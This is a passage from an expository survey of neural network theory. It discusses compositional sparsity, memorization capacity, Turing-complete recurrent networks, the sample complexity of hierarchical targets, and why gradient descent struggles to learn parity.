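Tomaso Poggio and several co-authors have made the much wider claim that every efficiently computable function has the structure that deep networks exploit. A function is efficiently computable if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can evaluate it in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of the input length. In *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, Poggio and Fraser (2024) call a function of d inputs compositionally sparse if it is a composition of functions that each have at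 most some constant number of inputs, and the number of these functions grows no faster than a fixed power of d. The eight-input tree is an example, with seven functions of two inputs each.

The proof records a Turing machine's computation in a table. The machine works on a row of cells, each holding one symbol, and at each step it changes only the cell at its current position. Each row of the table lists the contents of the cells after one step, with later steps below earlier ones. Each entry then depends on only three entries in the row above: the one directly over it and that entry's two neighbours. A computation of T steps gives about T² entries, so if T = d² there are about d⁴ small functions, each of which can be built from a few logic gates with at most three inputs.

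Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) published a proof along these lines in *Position*, and Poggio published another in October 2025 with the language model GPT-5 listed as co-author. Poggio also replaces each gate with a few neural units. A single ReLU unit, for example, can compute AND exactly. Exactness matters because a program may be a chain of millions of steps, and small errors could otherwise grow at every one. For real-valued targets, the network receives its inputs as binary digits. If the target has Lipschitz constant L, rounding the inputs to n digits adds an error of at most L/2ⁿ.

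In *On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality* (2025), Poggio and Xu acknowledged that some earlier statements of the claim "may have been imprecise and thus potentially misleading" and restated them with definitions and proofs.

One could object that the theorem only restates how computers work, since every program consists of small steps and therefore has a graph of small functions. Poggio and colleagues had noted this in 2016, adding that compositionality in such a broad sense does not guarantee good approximation by deep networks. The property is also too common to explain much. Both a function that recognizes faces and a secure cipher have it, but only the first could plausibly be learned from examples. The graph of a program can also be as deep as the program is long, so the theorem does not show that ten or a hundred layers are enough.

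Its defenders can reply that the class is still tiny compared with the class of all functions. Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, calls it exponentially smaller than the space of all continuous functions, and counting circuits illustrates the difference. There are 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ (2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰) yes-or-no functions of a hundred bits, but circuits with a million three-input gates can compute at most about 2 to the power 70 million of them. The curse of dimensionality concerns the larger class, so it need not apply to any function that people can compute. Poggio and Fraser add that statisticians who had assumed a compositional target no longer need that assumption. They see finding the right graph as the remaining difficulty.

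Poggio also derives the testable prediction that one could delete most of the weights in certain layers of a transformer, the design behind current language models, and leave each unit with a small number of connections that does not grow with the width. The 2026 essay cites reports that some language models tolerate the removal of up to 99% of their weights. But the theorem guarantees only that some sparse network computes the function, not that a trained network is close to it. The essay also says that training often requires dense networks with far more parameters than the solution needs.

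The reply shows convincingly that, if depth is unlimited, no efficiently computable function requires exponentially many units. It does not show that one hidden layer fails, since sums and parity are also efficiently computable and one hidden layer can handle them with few units. It also does not explain why training succeeds.

Danhofer and colleagues, who are proponents of compositional sparsity, acknowledge that it does not guarantee efficient training. They cite a 1986 result by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showing that small circuits can compute pseudorandom functions, under the standard assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. The natural-proofs barrier relies on the same kind of function. A method that could efficiently learn every small circuit from examples could predict the values of these functions and so tell them apart from random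 ones, which no efficient method can do. Under the same assumption, then, no efficient method can learn all compositionally sparse functions, whatever kind of network it uses.

The difficulty largely disappears if the examples include the intermediate results. A gate with three yes-or-no inputs has only eight possible input combinations, so a few examples of its inputs and outputs determine it. Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that this is why language models do better on hard problems when they write out their reasoning in steps. If the examples include only the inputs and the final output, a learner also has to discover the graph, and most functions have several. Poggio and Fraser leave open whether training can find one that works.

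## A list of labelled points: how much memory a network needs

In the cases so far, further layers saved units because the target had structure, such as folds, symmetry or a tree of simple steps. Depth also saves parameters when the target is a list of arbitrary labels, which has no structure. In this task, known as memorization, the network must output the right label at each of N given points, each a list of d numbers. Its outputs at other inputs do not matter.

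One hidden layer can always fit a finite list of distinct labelled points. Hornik and colleagues proved, in the same 1989 paper as their approximation theorem, that N units are enough for N points if the activation function reaches the values 0 and 1. They choose a direction along which no two points have the same coordinate, sort the points along it, and build the same kind of staircase as for a function of one input, with one step per point.

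Exclusive-or is an example with four points. The weighted sum x₁ + 2x₂ sends (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) to 0, 1, 2 and 3, and their labels are 0, 1, 1 and 0. Step units with thresholds 0, 1, 2 and 3 and output weights 0, 1, 0 and −1 reproduce these labels.

All N units use the same d input weights, so 2N + d numbers describe the network. Yang and Yang (2026) cite the same count for ReLU units in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*. For a million points with a thousand inputs each, that is about two million numbers.

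### Fewer units but no fewer parameters

Eric Baum showed in 1988 that about N/d step units can reproduce any yes-or-no labels on N points in d dimensions, if no flat cut passes through more than d of the points. The network only has to single out the points with the rarer label, of which there are at most N/2. A flat cut can pass through any d of these, and two step units, one just on each side of the cut, form a slab too thin to contain any other point. About N/(2d) slabs, or N/d units, are therefore enough to cover them all. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) reports a later result that 4N/d ReLU units can reproduce any real-number labels.

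For a million points with a thousand inputs each, Baum's network has only a thousand hidden units. But each unit has a thousand input weights, so the network has 1,002,001 parameters, or about one per point.

A second hidden layer has a similar effect. In *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) showed that two hidden layers can memorize most datasets with on the order of √N units. But two layers of √N units have N weights between them, so the number of parameters is still of order N.

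### Packing the labels into digits

Vardi and colleagues reduced the number of parameters needed. Their theorem covers N points within a distance r of the origin and at least δ apart, each with one of C possible labels. A ReLU network of width 12 can reproduce all the labels with on the order of √(N log N) parameters, provided that r, 1/δ and C grow no faster than a fixed power of N and the input dimension d stays fixed. For a million points, that is about 3,700 parameters, ignoring constant factors.

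The network has three parts. The first projects the points onto a line, as Hornik and colleagues did, and stretches the line until neighbouring points are at least 2 apart. Rounding the positions down then gives each point a different whole number.

The second part of the network divides the sorted points into groups and stores two large whole numbers for each group. One contains the positions of the group's points, written one after another in binary, and the other contains their labels. Suppose a group has points at positions 3, 5 and 12 with labels 1, 0 and 1. With four digits per position, the first number is 0011 0101 1100, or 860, and the second is 101, or 5. Given an input, this part uses a staircase with one step per group to find the right group, and passes on that group's two numbers.

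The third part reads these numbers from left to right. For an input at position 5, it reads 0011, which does not match, and then 0101, which does, so it outputs the second label, 0. Each digit takes only a few units. If z is a binary fraction with three digits, for example, then

8 max(0, z − 3/8) − 8 max(0, z − 1/2)

is its first digit. For z = 0.101, or 5/8, this gives 2 − 1 = 1. Doubling z and subtracting the digit leaves 0.010, and the next layer can read the next digit in the same way. Vardi and colleagues adapt Telgarsky's sawtooth to do this for long numbers.

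The square root comes from balancing the last two parts. A million groups of one point would need a million steps in the staircase, and a single group of a million points would need a million rounds of reading. A thousand groups of a thousand points need about a thousand steps and a thousand rounds.

The constant factors are large, though. Yang and Yang give an exact formula for the size of a similar network. For a million evenly spaced points between −1 and 1 with two possible labels, the formula gives 8,926 hidden layers of 30 units under one choice of settings, or about 8.3 million parameters. That is four times as many as the staircase uses. But for a trillion points, the formula gives about 11 billion parameters, compared with two trillion for the staircase.

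A network with one hidden layer cannot save parameters this way. Vardi and colleagues' construction with L layers needs about N/L parameters, up to logarithmic factors, and known limits on what ReLU networks can label show that no construction can do much better. Width can replace depth, but in Yang and Yang's construction, a network ten times as wide with about a tenth of the layers has about ten times as many parameters.

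The condition on distances is also necessary. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1997 that a network needs on the order of N parameters to be able to memorize every set of N points, however close together. Yang and Yang cite a recent result by Jonathan Siegel that a network needs this many even for two labels if the points may be exponentially close. In the construction above, each position would then be about N digits long.

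### Counting bits

There are 2ᴺ ways to give yes-or-no labels to N points. A network with a fixed layout and W parameters of B bits each has at most 2^(WB) different settings, so it can produce all the labellings only if WB is at least N. For a million points, a thousand parameters would need a thousand bits each. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the network needs at least 31,250 parameters, whatever its depth.

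Vardi and colleagues show that networks can come close to this limit. With B bits per parameter, for any B up to √N, about N/B parameters are enough, again up to logarithmic factors. Precision beyond √N bits does not help, because a ReLU network needs at least on the order of √N parameters even with unlimited precision.

In Vardi and colleagues' main construction, the number of parameters and the bits per parameter are both of order √(N log N), so the total is of order N log N bits. The one-layer staircase needs about the same total, because each of its N thresholds needs on the order of log N digits. Depth therefore reduces the number of parameters here but not the memory. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether standard training methods can find networks with so few parameters.

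### A fixed number of units for any accuracy

Some activation functions make it even clearer how little the number of units can mean. Guliyev and Ismailov (2016), in *A single hidden layer feedforward network with only one neuron*, constructed a smooth sigmoidal function s for which one hidden unit is enough to approximate any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1. For every such function f and every error ε, there are numbers c₀, c₁ and θ such that c₁ s(αx − θ) + c₀ is within ε of f everywhere on the interval. The number α is fixed in advance.

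They build their activation function from a list of all polynomials with fractions as coefficients, putting a flattened copy of each on its own stretch of the graph, one after another out to infinity. Weierstrass's theorem guarantees that some polynomial in the list is close to f. The bias θ selects the stretch containing that polynomial's copy, and c₀ and c₁ undo the flattening.

Almost all of the network's information about f is therefore in θ, which has to be a very long number. In Guliyev and Ismailov's list, the polynomial 0.37x − x² is at a position with 1,140 decimal digits. They warn that for some functions a computer cannot produce the position.

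With two or more inputs, no fixed number of units in one hidden layer is enough, but two hidden layers can use the same trick on the one-variable functions in Kolmogorov's formula. Vitaly Maiorov and Allan Pinkus showed in 1999 that, for d inputs, 3d units in the first layer and 6d + 3 in the second can reach any accuracy. In 2014 Ismailov lowered the total to 3d + 2, or 302 units for a hundred inputs. In *Approximation capability of two hidden layer feedforward neural networks with fixed weights* (2021), Guliyev and Ismailov reached the same total with fixed first-layer weights and an activation function that a computer can evaluate. But their formula gives each of the d first-layer units a different bias for every second-layer unit it feeds. If every unit has only one bias, as in the definition used here, the first layer needs d(2d + 2) units, or 20,200 for a hundred inputs, though this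 number still does not depend on the accuracy.

*Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* gives an example without a catalogue. The formula

θ₁ cos(θ₂ cos(⌊θ₃x⌋)),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, can approximate any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 with three parameters. The innermost part cuts the interval into short pieces and numbers them k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. A single, usually enormous, θ₂ can bring the angle θ₂ cos k as close as desired to a chosen angle, apart from full turns, for all the pieces at once. One number thus stores a value for every piece.

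The same paper expresses the standard approximation rates in bits. For functions of d inputs with r bounded derivatives, any method needs at least on the order of ε^(−d/r) bits to guarantee a typical error of ε. With two inputs, one derivative and an error of 0.01, that is 10,000 bits. Very deep ReLU networks need only about ε^(−d/(2r)) parameters, or 100 in this example. They can get below the parameter limit of DeVore and colleagues because their parameters can jump when the target changes slightly. But to store 10,000 bits, the 100 parameters must hold an average of at least 100 bits each.

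This is only a minimum. Small errors in the weights of a deep network can grow at every layer, and the paper's general estimate allows 10,000 bits per parameter, or a million in total, although a more careful construction might need fewer. For polynomials and one-hidden-layer networks, the number of bits per parameter grows only logarithmically with the number of parameters. The paper concludes that no method fundamentally beats the classical ones when they are compared by the number of bits they need, and attributes Barron's dimension-free rate to how few bits it takes to specify a function in his class.

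### Memory from one input to the next

A network also needs another kind of memory if its input arrives as a sequence. The universal approximation theorems assume a fixed number of inputs, and a feedforward network, in which signals travel only from input to output, keeps nothing from one input to the next.

Suppose bits arrive one at a time and the network has to output how many have been 1 so far. A network with a hundred inputs can add up a hundred bits, but it has no input for the next one. If it receives one bit at a time instead, it gives the same output for the fiftieth 1 as for the first.

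A recurrent network solves this by feeding its units' outputs back in at the next step. One ReLU unit is then enough to count:

h(t) = max(0, h(t − 1) + x(t)), starting from h(0) = 0.

For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the state h takes the values 1, 1, 2 and 3. Two recurrent ReLU units can track parity by applying the exclusive-or formula to the previous answer and the new bit, whereas a feedforward network with one hidden layer needs more units for longer sequences. Running the recurrent network for T steps is equivalent to passing the signal through T hidden layers that share their weights and each receive one new bit, so depth grows with the length of the input while the number of parameters stays fixed.

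The counter needs more digits as the count grows. If n units hold B bits each, the network has at most 2^(nB) different states. It cannot check, for example, whether a run of ones is followed by an equally long run of zeros when the runs can be any length, because it would need a different state for each length.

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, removed this limit by letting the states be fractions with any number of digits. Their activation function s(t) is 0 for negative t, t from 0 to 1, and 1 above that. They proved this theorem:

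If a Turing machine can compute a function from bit strings to bit strings, some finite recurrent network with fractions as weights computes it exactly. When the machine takes T steps, the network takes 4T steps plus a number proportional to the length of the input.

One such network can run any program, as a universal Turing machine can. Siegelmann and Sontag showed in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (1991) that fewer than 100,000 units are enough. They lowered this bound to 1,058 in the 1992 paper and later to 886.

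The proof stores a Turing machine's tape as two stacks, one for the cells on each side of the machine's current position. A stack is a list that can be read and changed only at the top. Each stack is encoded as a number q between 0 and 1, written in base 4, with the digit 1 for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1. For example, a stack with a 1 on top and a 0 below it has q = 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16.

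The network reads the top symbol by computing s(4q − 2), which is 1 here because 4q − 2 = 1.25. Removing that symbol gives 4q − 3 = 1/4, the value for a stack with only the 0 left. Adding a 1 on top changes q to q/4 + 3/4. A stack with 0 on top has q between 1/4 and 1/2, and one with 1 on top has q of at least 3/4. This gap lets a continuous activation function tell them apart. In ordinary binary, the two kinds of stack could have values arbitrarily close together.

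Each stored symbol takes up two binary digits, so the usual 64-bit number format, which has 53 significant binary digits, can hold about 26 symbols. With any fixed precision, the network again has finitely many states, as does a network of step units, because each unit outputs only 0 or 1. The theorem therefore depends on unlimited precision, since the number of digits limits how much tape the network can store.

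If the weights can be any real numbers, the networks can compute functions that no Turing machine can, because the infinitely many digits of one weight can hold an infinite table of answers. Siegelmann and Sontag excluded this by restricting the weights and states to fractions.

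## Hierarchical targets: how many examples are needed

A network that memorizes labelled points may output anything between them. To learn a target, it must also be right on new inputs, and question 5 is how many examples that takes. Statisticians divide the error of a fitted network into two parts. The approximation error is the gap between the target and the best network of the given size. The estimation error is the additional error from choosing the parameters using a limited number of examples, which may be noisy. Adding units reduces the approximation error but increases the estimation error, because there are more parameters to determine.

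### Barron's bound for one hidden layer

In 1994 Barron worked out this trade-off for one hidden layer. With n sigmoidal units, d inputs and N examples, the mean-square error of the best-fitting network is at most of the order of

C²/n + (nd/N) log N.

The first term comes from his approximation theorem. C is the same constant as before, except that it uses the sum of the absolute values of the entries of ω as a wave's frequency.

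The second term comes from counting networks. Barron rounds each of the roughly nd parameters to a fine grid, which leaves a finite number of networks, and the logarithm of that number is about nd log N. The more networks there are, the more likely it is that a bad one fits the examples by luck. This adds an error of about (nd log N)/N, the logarithm of the number of networks divided by the number of examples.

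For C = 5, ten inputs and a million examples, the terms are as follows, ignoring constant factors:

| Units | Approximation | Estimation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.500 | 0.007 | 0.507 |
| 425 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.118 |
| 5,000 | 0.005 | 0.691 | 0.696 |

The best width is about C √(N/(d log N)), which gives an error of order C √((d/N) log N). Barron shows that one can reach this error without knowing C by penalizing the number of parameters and letting the data determine the width.

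For these hierarchical targets, halving the error takes roughly four times as many examples, whatever the number of inputs. For functions known only to have bounded slope, the best possible error falls like N^(−2/(2 + d)), where N is the number of examples and d is the number of inputs. With a hundred inputs, halving the error then takes 2⁵¹ times as many examples.

Barron's bound assumes the best-fitting parameters, which training may fail to find. It is also of little use when C is huge, as it is for many radial functions and many products of one-variable functions. Barron notes that "more elaborate networks" might estimate some of these functions accurately.

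### Targets composed of simple steps

In *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, Schmidt-Hieber (2017) proved that deep networks can do better when the target is a composition, such as a tree of two-variable functions. In his setting, each label is the target's value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

A rough count shows how many examples composition can save. Suppose the target is a general function of eight variables with limited steepness, and we want a mean-square error of 0.01, or a typical error of about 0.1. A lookup table then needs cells about 0.1 wide, or 10⁸ cells in all. Averaging out the noise to the same accuracy takes about a hundred examples per cell, or 10¹⁰ in total. A function of two variables needs only a hundred cells and about 10⁴ examples.

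Schmidt-Hieber's theorem gives the same numbers for composed targets. If each step has at most t variables and smoothness β of at least 1 (roughly, β bounded derivatives), a suitable deep network has a mean-square error of about

N^(−2β/(2β + t)).

For β = 1 and an error of 0.01, that means 10¹⁰ examples if some step has eight variables and 10⁴ if every step has two. The total number of inputs affects only the constant factor. This holds even though the examples contain only the inputs and the final output, not the intermediate results.

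A step with many variables does not slow the rate if it is smooth enough. In a sum f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), the last step has d variables, but addition is infinitely smooth, so the rate is that of a one-variable function. Composing steps rougher than β = 1, however, gives a function rougher than any of them. For example, the square root has smoothness ½, and taking it twice gives the fourth root, which has smoothness ¼.

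Schmidt-Hieber also proved a matching lower bound, which shows that under mild conditions no method has a faster rate for all targets of this type. But his upper bound contains an additional factor of about (log N)³, which is nearly 800 at 10⁴ examples, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at that sample size. He thinks the factor is probably an artifact of the proof, but he also did not try to make the constants small.

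The number of hidden layers in Schmidt-Hieber's network must grow like log N, and most of the network's parameters must be zero. In the two-variable case with 10⁴ training examples, about 900 parameters are non-zero, ignoring constants. The network must also come close to the smallest possible training error, and he shows that any shortfall carries over to the error on new inputs. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) removes the need for zeros and obtains a rate that again depends on the largest step.

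### Methods that cannot match this

Schmidt-Hieber proved that wavelet series, which build a function from a fixed collection of short, localized waves, cannot exploit composition. His proof uses targets of the form h(x₁ + … + x_d), where h is an unknown function of one variable. With eight inputs, an h of limited steepness and an error of 0.01, wavelets need on the order of 10¹⁰ examples, while a deep network needs on the order of 10³.

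Similar results cover kernel methods, which predict the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs, as scored by a measure fixed in advance. The prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. Statisticians call any method of this form a linear estimator. If such a method does well on two targets, it also does well on their average, because its prediction for the average is the average of its predictions for the two. So a linear estimator that can learn every target in a class can also learn all their averages, which may be far more varied. For example, the product of a hundred cosines is an average of ridge functions, so a linear estimator that learned all of those ridge functions would also learn the product.

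*Benefit of deep learning with non-convex noisy gradient descent* (2020) uses this argument to show that, when its targets have many inputs, the error of every linear estimator falls barely faster than 1/√N. Deep networks do better on these targets, even when trained by gradient descent with added noise. *Deep learning is adaptive to intrinsic dimensionality of model smoothness* (2019) proves a similar gap for smooth functions of a few weighted sums of the inputs.

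*A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) finds an exponential disadvantage for the neural tangent kernel, a kernel method that describes extremely wide networks whose weights barely change during training. For a composition of L layers of width w, the best possible error with N examples is between about Lw²/N and L²w²/N, so the number of examples needed is roughly the number of parameters, Lw², to within a factor of L.

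None of these lower bounds applies to a one-hidden-layer network that adapts its units, and Schmidt-Hieber's target h(x₁ + … + x_d) is itself a ridge function. The bounds therefore show that adapting to the target helps, as Barron's lower bound for fixed features did, but not that depth does. The rates Schmidt-Hieber quotes for one hidden layer are slower than his own, but they are only upper limits on the error. One of them guarantees an error of 0.01 for general functions of eight variables from 10¹⁵ examples, though far fewer may be enough.

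### Trained networks and shrinking dimensions

Results about the best-fitting network leave open whether training finds it. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, studied gradient descent on targets that reduce the inputs to fewer and fewer numbers. Their single-index hierarchical target is

f(x) = g(h), where h = [a₁P(w₁·x) + … + a_mP(w_m·x)] / √m.

The d inputs are independent and Gaussian. The target depends on them only through m = d^ε perpendicular directions, the w's, with ε between 0 and 1. For example, with 10,000 inputs and ε = ½, there are 100 directions. A polynomial P of degree k combines the input's components along these directions into a single number h, the index, and the target applies a function g of one variable to h. A multi-index target computes several such numbers, h₁ to h_r, and applies a function g of r variables to them. Deeper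 versions split the directions into groups, compute one number per group, and repeat this several times.

Dandi and colleagues measure the number of examples, N, by the exponent κ in N = d^κ, where d is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, κ = 1.5 means a million examples and κ = 2 means a hundred million. Their main example uses ε = ½, a polynomial P with parts of degree two and three, and the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function, for g.

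A kernel method does not use the 100 special directions. It learns the target one degree at a time, and learning the part of degree j takes about dʲ examples, roughly the number of coefficients in a polynomial of that degree. It therefore learns nothing until κ = 2, when it can fit the quadratic part, and it can fit the cubic part at κ = 3.

A one-hidden-layer network can align its input weights with the special directions. Finding 100 directions with 10,000 coordinates each means finding a million numbers, which takes about a million examples, or κ = 1 + ε = 1.5. The remaining problem has 100 inputs instead of 10,000, so the output weights can fit the cubic part of the target with about 100³ examples, again a million. But the next part has degree six, which takes about 100⁶ examples, or κ = 3.

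With two hidden layers, the first layer finds the same directions. The second layer then learns h, which takes another million examples because h is a cubic polynomial in 100 variables. The remaining function, g, has only one variable and needs very few more. The layers reduce the number of dimensions from 10,000 to 100 to 1, and the network learns the whole target at κ = 1.5.

For 10,000 inputs, the estimates are these, with constants omitted:

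| Method | Quadratic part | Cubic part | Degree-six part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | 10⁸ | 10¹² | 10²⁴ |
| One hidden layer | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 10¹² |
| Two hidden layers | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |

Only some of this has been proved. The limit for kernel methods rests on an earlier proof by Song Mei and colleagues. Dandi and colleagues proved the result for networks with two hidden layers when the target is single-index and the training procedure is a special one. It trains one layer at a time on separate batches of examples, resets the second layer, and then updates it in a single large step, rescaled to account for correlations between the first layer's outputs. They also set all the a's to 1 and restricted g and P. For deeper targets, they proved only that a layer can learn the next index if the layers before it have already learned their parts perfectly.

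Their limit for one hidden layer rests on a heuristic argument. It assumes that once the first layer has learned the directions, its units act like random features of the 100 remaining variables. A better way of training one hidden layer might avoid this limit.

Simulations with fewer inputs broadly support the theory. Networks with one and two hidden layers both began to learn near κ = 1.5, before the kernel method did, and the error of the two-layer networks then fell below the lowest error predicted for one layer. Training all layers together by ordinary backpropagation worked about as well as training them one at a time, so layer-by-layer training seems to matter more for the proof than for performance.

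### Learning a quadratic feature

Earlier, in 2023, Eshaan Nichani, Alex Damian and Jason Lee studied targets g(q(x)), where q is a quadratic polynomial in all d inputs. They kept the first of two hidden layers random and fixed, and trained the second with a single gradient step. Weighted sums of the random units can already express any quadratic function of the inputs, and the gradient step picks out q. This takes about d⁴ examples, which Wang, Nichani and Lee later lowered to about d².

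If g is a polynomial of degree five, the whole target has degree ten, and a kernel method needs about d¹⁰ examples. For a hundred inputs that is 10²⁰, compared with 10⁸ in the original result and 10⁴ in the improved one. Nichani, Damian and Lee also constructed a function and proved that gradient descent learns it efficiently with two hidden layers, while no network with one hidden layer can learn it efficiently.

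*Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) replaces gradient descent with explicit calculations, which are easier to analyse. In its simplest target, d^ε quadratic functions of the d inputs feed into another quadratic function, so the target has degree four. With 100 inputs and ε = ½, there are ten inner functions with 5,050 coefficients each, which makes 50,500 coefficients to find.

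To find these features, the method multiplies all pairs of quadratic features of each example, weights the products by the label, and averages over the examples to get a large matrix. Directions that affect the label should have unusually large eigenvalues, the factors by which the matrix stretches its principal directions. In a simulation with a hundred input variables and a million examples, ten eigenvalues stood apart from the rest. Repeating the calculation on the ten recovered features gives the outer function.

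Tabanelli and colleagues predict that this takes about d^(2 + ε) examples, here 100,000, compared with d⁴, or 100 million, for a kernel method. The prediction depends on a conjecture that the largest eigenvalues identify the inner functions. Their theorems cover only ε below ⅓, although the simulations at ε = ½ agree with the formula.

### The random hierarchy model

In 2024 Francesco Cagnetta, Leonardo Petrini and colleagues introduced the random hierarchy model, a test case that generates inputs with a grammar. The grammar replaces a label at the top with a string of s symbols, then each of these with s more, and so on for L levels. Every symbol has m possible replacements, one of which is chosen at random each time. The network receives the sᴸ symbols at the bottom and must predict the label.

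With s = 2 and m = 2, for example, the label A might become bc or db. If b can become ef or gg, and c can become he or fh, then bc produces the input efhe, effh, gghe or ggfh. The pairs ef and gg are synonyms, since both stand for b. No pair may stand for two different symbols, so each input has only one possible label.

According to Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, the experiments and heuristic arguments of Cagnetta and colleagues indicate that deep networks need a number of examples that scales as mᴸ, and shallow ones a number that scales as m to the power sᴸ. With s = 2 and m = 8, the difference is:

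| Levels | Input length | Deep | Shallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 512 | 17 million |
| 4 | 16 | 4,096 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

If each level also has eight symbols, the number of examples a shallow network needs equals the number of inputs the grammar can produce, so the network would have to see roughly all of them.

A deep network can avoid this by discovering synonyms. Since ef and gg both stand for b, they occur equally often with any given label, whereas pairs that stand for different symbols usually don't. A learner can therefore group the pairs by how often they occur with each label and give each group a common code. This undoes one level of the grammar and makes the input s times shorter, and the learner can then repeat the process.

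The bottom level is the hardest because its symbols are furthest from the label. At level l the differences in frequency are about m^(−l/2). Random fluctuations in N examples are about 1/√N, so detecting the differences takes about mˡ examples. The bottom level therefore needs about mᴸ examples, and the levels above it add little to that total.

Ren and colleagues proved that gradient descent can do this. They train a convolutional network with L layers, one layer at a time from the bottom up. Each layer applies fixed random cosine units to a group of s symbols, and training adjusts only the weights that combine their outputs to predict the label. The loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of these weights. The trained layer turns each group into an estimate of the label's probabilities. Synonyms get nearly the same estimate, which serves as their common code. Training uses about mᴸ examples,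 up to smaller factors, and the width and number of training steps also stay manageable.

The proof requires the frequency differences to be large enough, which Ren and colleagues verify for randomly chosen rules within a certain range of sizes. The proof does not cover shallow networks, so the claim that one hidden layer needs exponentially many examples remains a conjecture, although the experiments support it.

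### Do natural data have this structure?

All of these results about training use synthetic data, and the learner often starts with much of the structure built in. Ren and colleagues group their network's inputs using the known number of symbols each rule produces, so its layers match the levels of the grammar. Dandi and colleagues give their targets a sequence of shrinking dimensions, which successive layers can exploit. Such choices make proofs possible, but they also favour deep networks.

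The evidence that natural data have this hierarchical structure is mostly indirect. Linguists have long described sentences with grammars that build phrases out of smaller phrases. Tabanelli and colleagues point out that the early layers of trained networks detect simple features, such as edges in images and groups of short word sequences in text, and later layers combine them. The CIFAR-10 experiment of Poggio and colleagues, in which local connections helped more than shared weights, also fits a hierarchy of small patches. Schmidt-Hieber sees a further hint in the observation that deep learning outperforms other methods only on large datasets. This is how a method would behave if it exploited hidden structure to reduce its error at a fast rate as examples were added, but with large constants in the error.

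None of this shows that natural targets have steps as small, or levels as separate, as the theorems require. Schmidt-Hieber says only that such structure is "conceivable" in practical problems. The random hierarchy model fixes the length of phrases and forbids ambiguity, but phrases in real sentences vary in length, and a word such as "duck" can be a noun or a verb. Dandi and colleagues assume independent Gaussian inputs, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated.

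Ren and colleagues also require the label to be correlated with small parts of the input, so that the lowest layer can learn something before the others have. Without such correlations, a hierarchical target can be hard to learn even for deep networks. One example is a multi-index target that outputs only the sign of h₁h₂h₃, which violates the conditions of Dandi and colleagues because no single index gives any information about the output.

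## Parity and staircase functions: what gradient-based training finds

Like the sign of h₁h₂h₃, parity (whether an odd number of inputs are on) is hard to learn because no single input gives any information about the answer. One small hidden layer can compute parity, so a failure to learn it is not evidence that the network is too small.

Four threshold units can compute the parity of four inputs. Each unit sums the inputs, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, and the units have thresholds 1, 2, 3 and 4 and output weights 1, −1, 1 and −1. For the input (1, 0, 1, 1) the sum is 3, so the first three units are on and the output is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Each additional input that is on turns on one more unit, so the output alternates between 0 and 1. The same construction works for d inputs with d units. To compute the parity of only some of the inputs, the network gives the others a weight of zero.

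### A gradient that is almost the same for every subset

Suppose the label is the parity of an unknown subset S of the inputs, which training has to find. Thirty inputs have 2³⁰ subsets, about a billion. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 for S, and forty random examples determine S with a probability above 99.9%. A computer can then solve the equations by Gaussian elimination.

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the average error changes with that weight, rather than by solving equations. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proved that, for parity, this rate of change is almost the same whichever subset of the input bits determines the answer.

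Their argument is simplest if an input that is on has the value −1 and one that is off has the value 1. The parity of S is then the product of the inputs in S, written h_S(x), which is −1 when an odd number of them are on. Let N(x) be the network's output and gⱼ(x) the rate at which it changes with the j-th weight. If the loss is half the mean-square error, its derivative with respect to that weight is

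average of N(x) gⱼ(x) − average of h_S(x) gⱼ(x).

Only the second average depends on S. Two different parities multiply to give another parity, for example x₁x₂ · x₂x₃ = x₁x₃, because x₂² = 1. When all inputs are equally likely, that product averages to zero. The 2ᵈ parities are therefore mutually perpendicular, like the waves in Barron's argument about fixed features. The function gⱼ has only a limited mean square to share among them, so its average product with a typical parity is tiny. Adding up all the weights gives this theorem:

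For a randomly chosen subset S, the variance of the gradient is at most G²/2ᵈ, where G² is the mean squared length of the list (g₁(x), g₂(x), …).

With thirty inputs, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset therefore has a typical length of at most G/32,768. With a hundred inputs it is below G/10¹⁵, close to the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic. The bound depends on the architecture only through G, so extra layers do not help unless they make the gradient exponentially large.

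Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units on random parities of d inputs, although 3d/2 units are enough to compute any such parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew. At about thirty inputs, the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

Parity is hard to learn when the subset is large and unknown. If the subset has only three of the thirty inputs, there are 4,060 candidates, and the problem is manageable. The theorem also concerns gradients averaged over all inputs, whereas stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities in polynomial time with small enough batches and carefully constructed initial weights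 that do not depend on the subset. The result doesn't apply to ordinary random initial weights, but it shows that the variance bound, though strong evidence against gradient-based training, doesn't prove that every version must fail.

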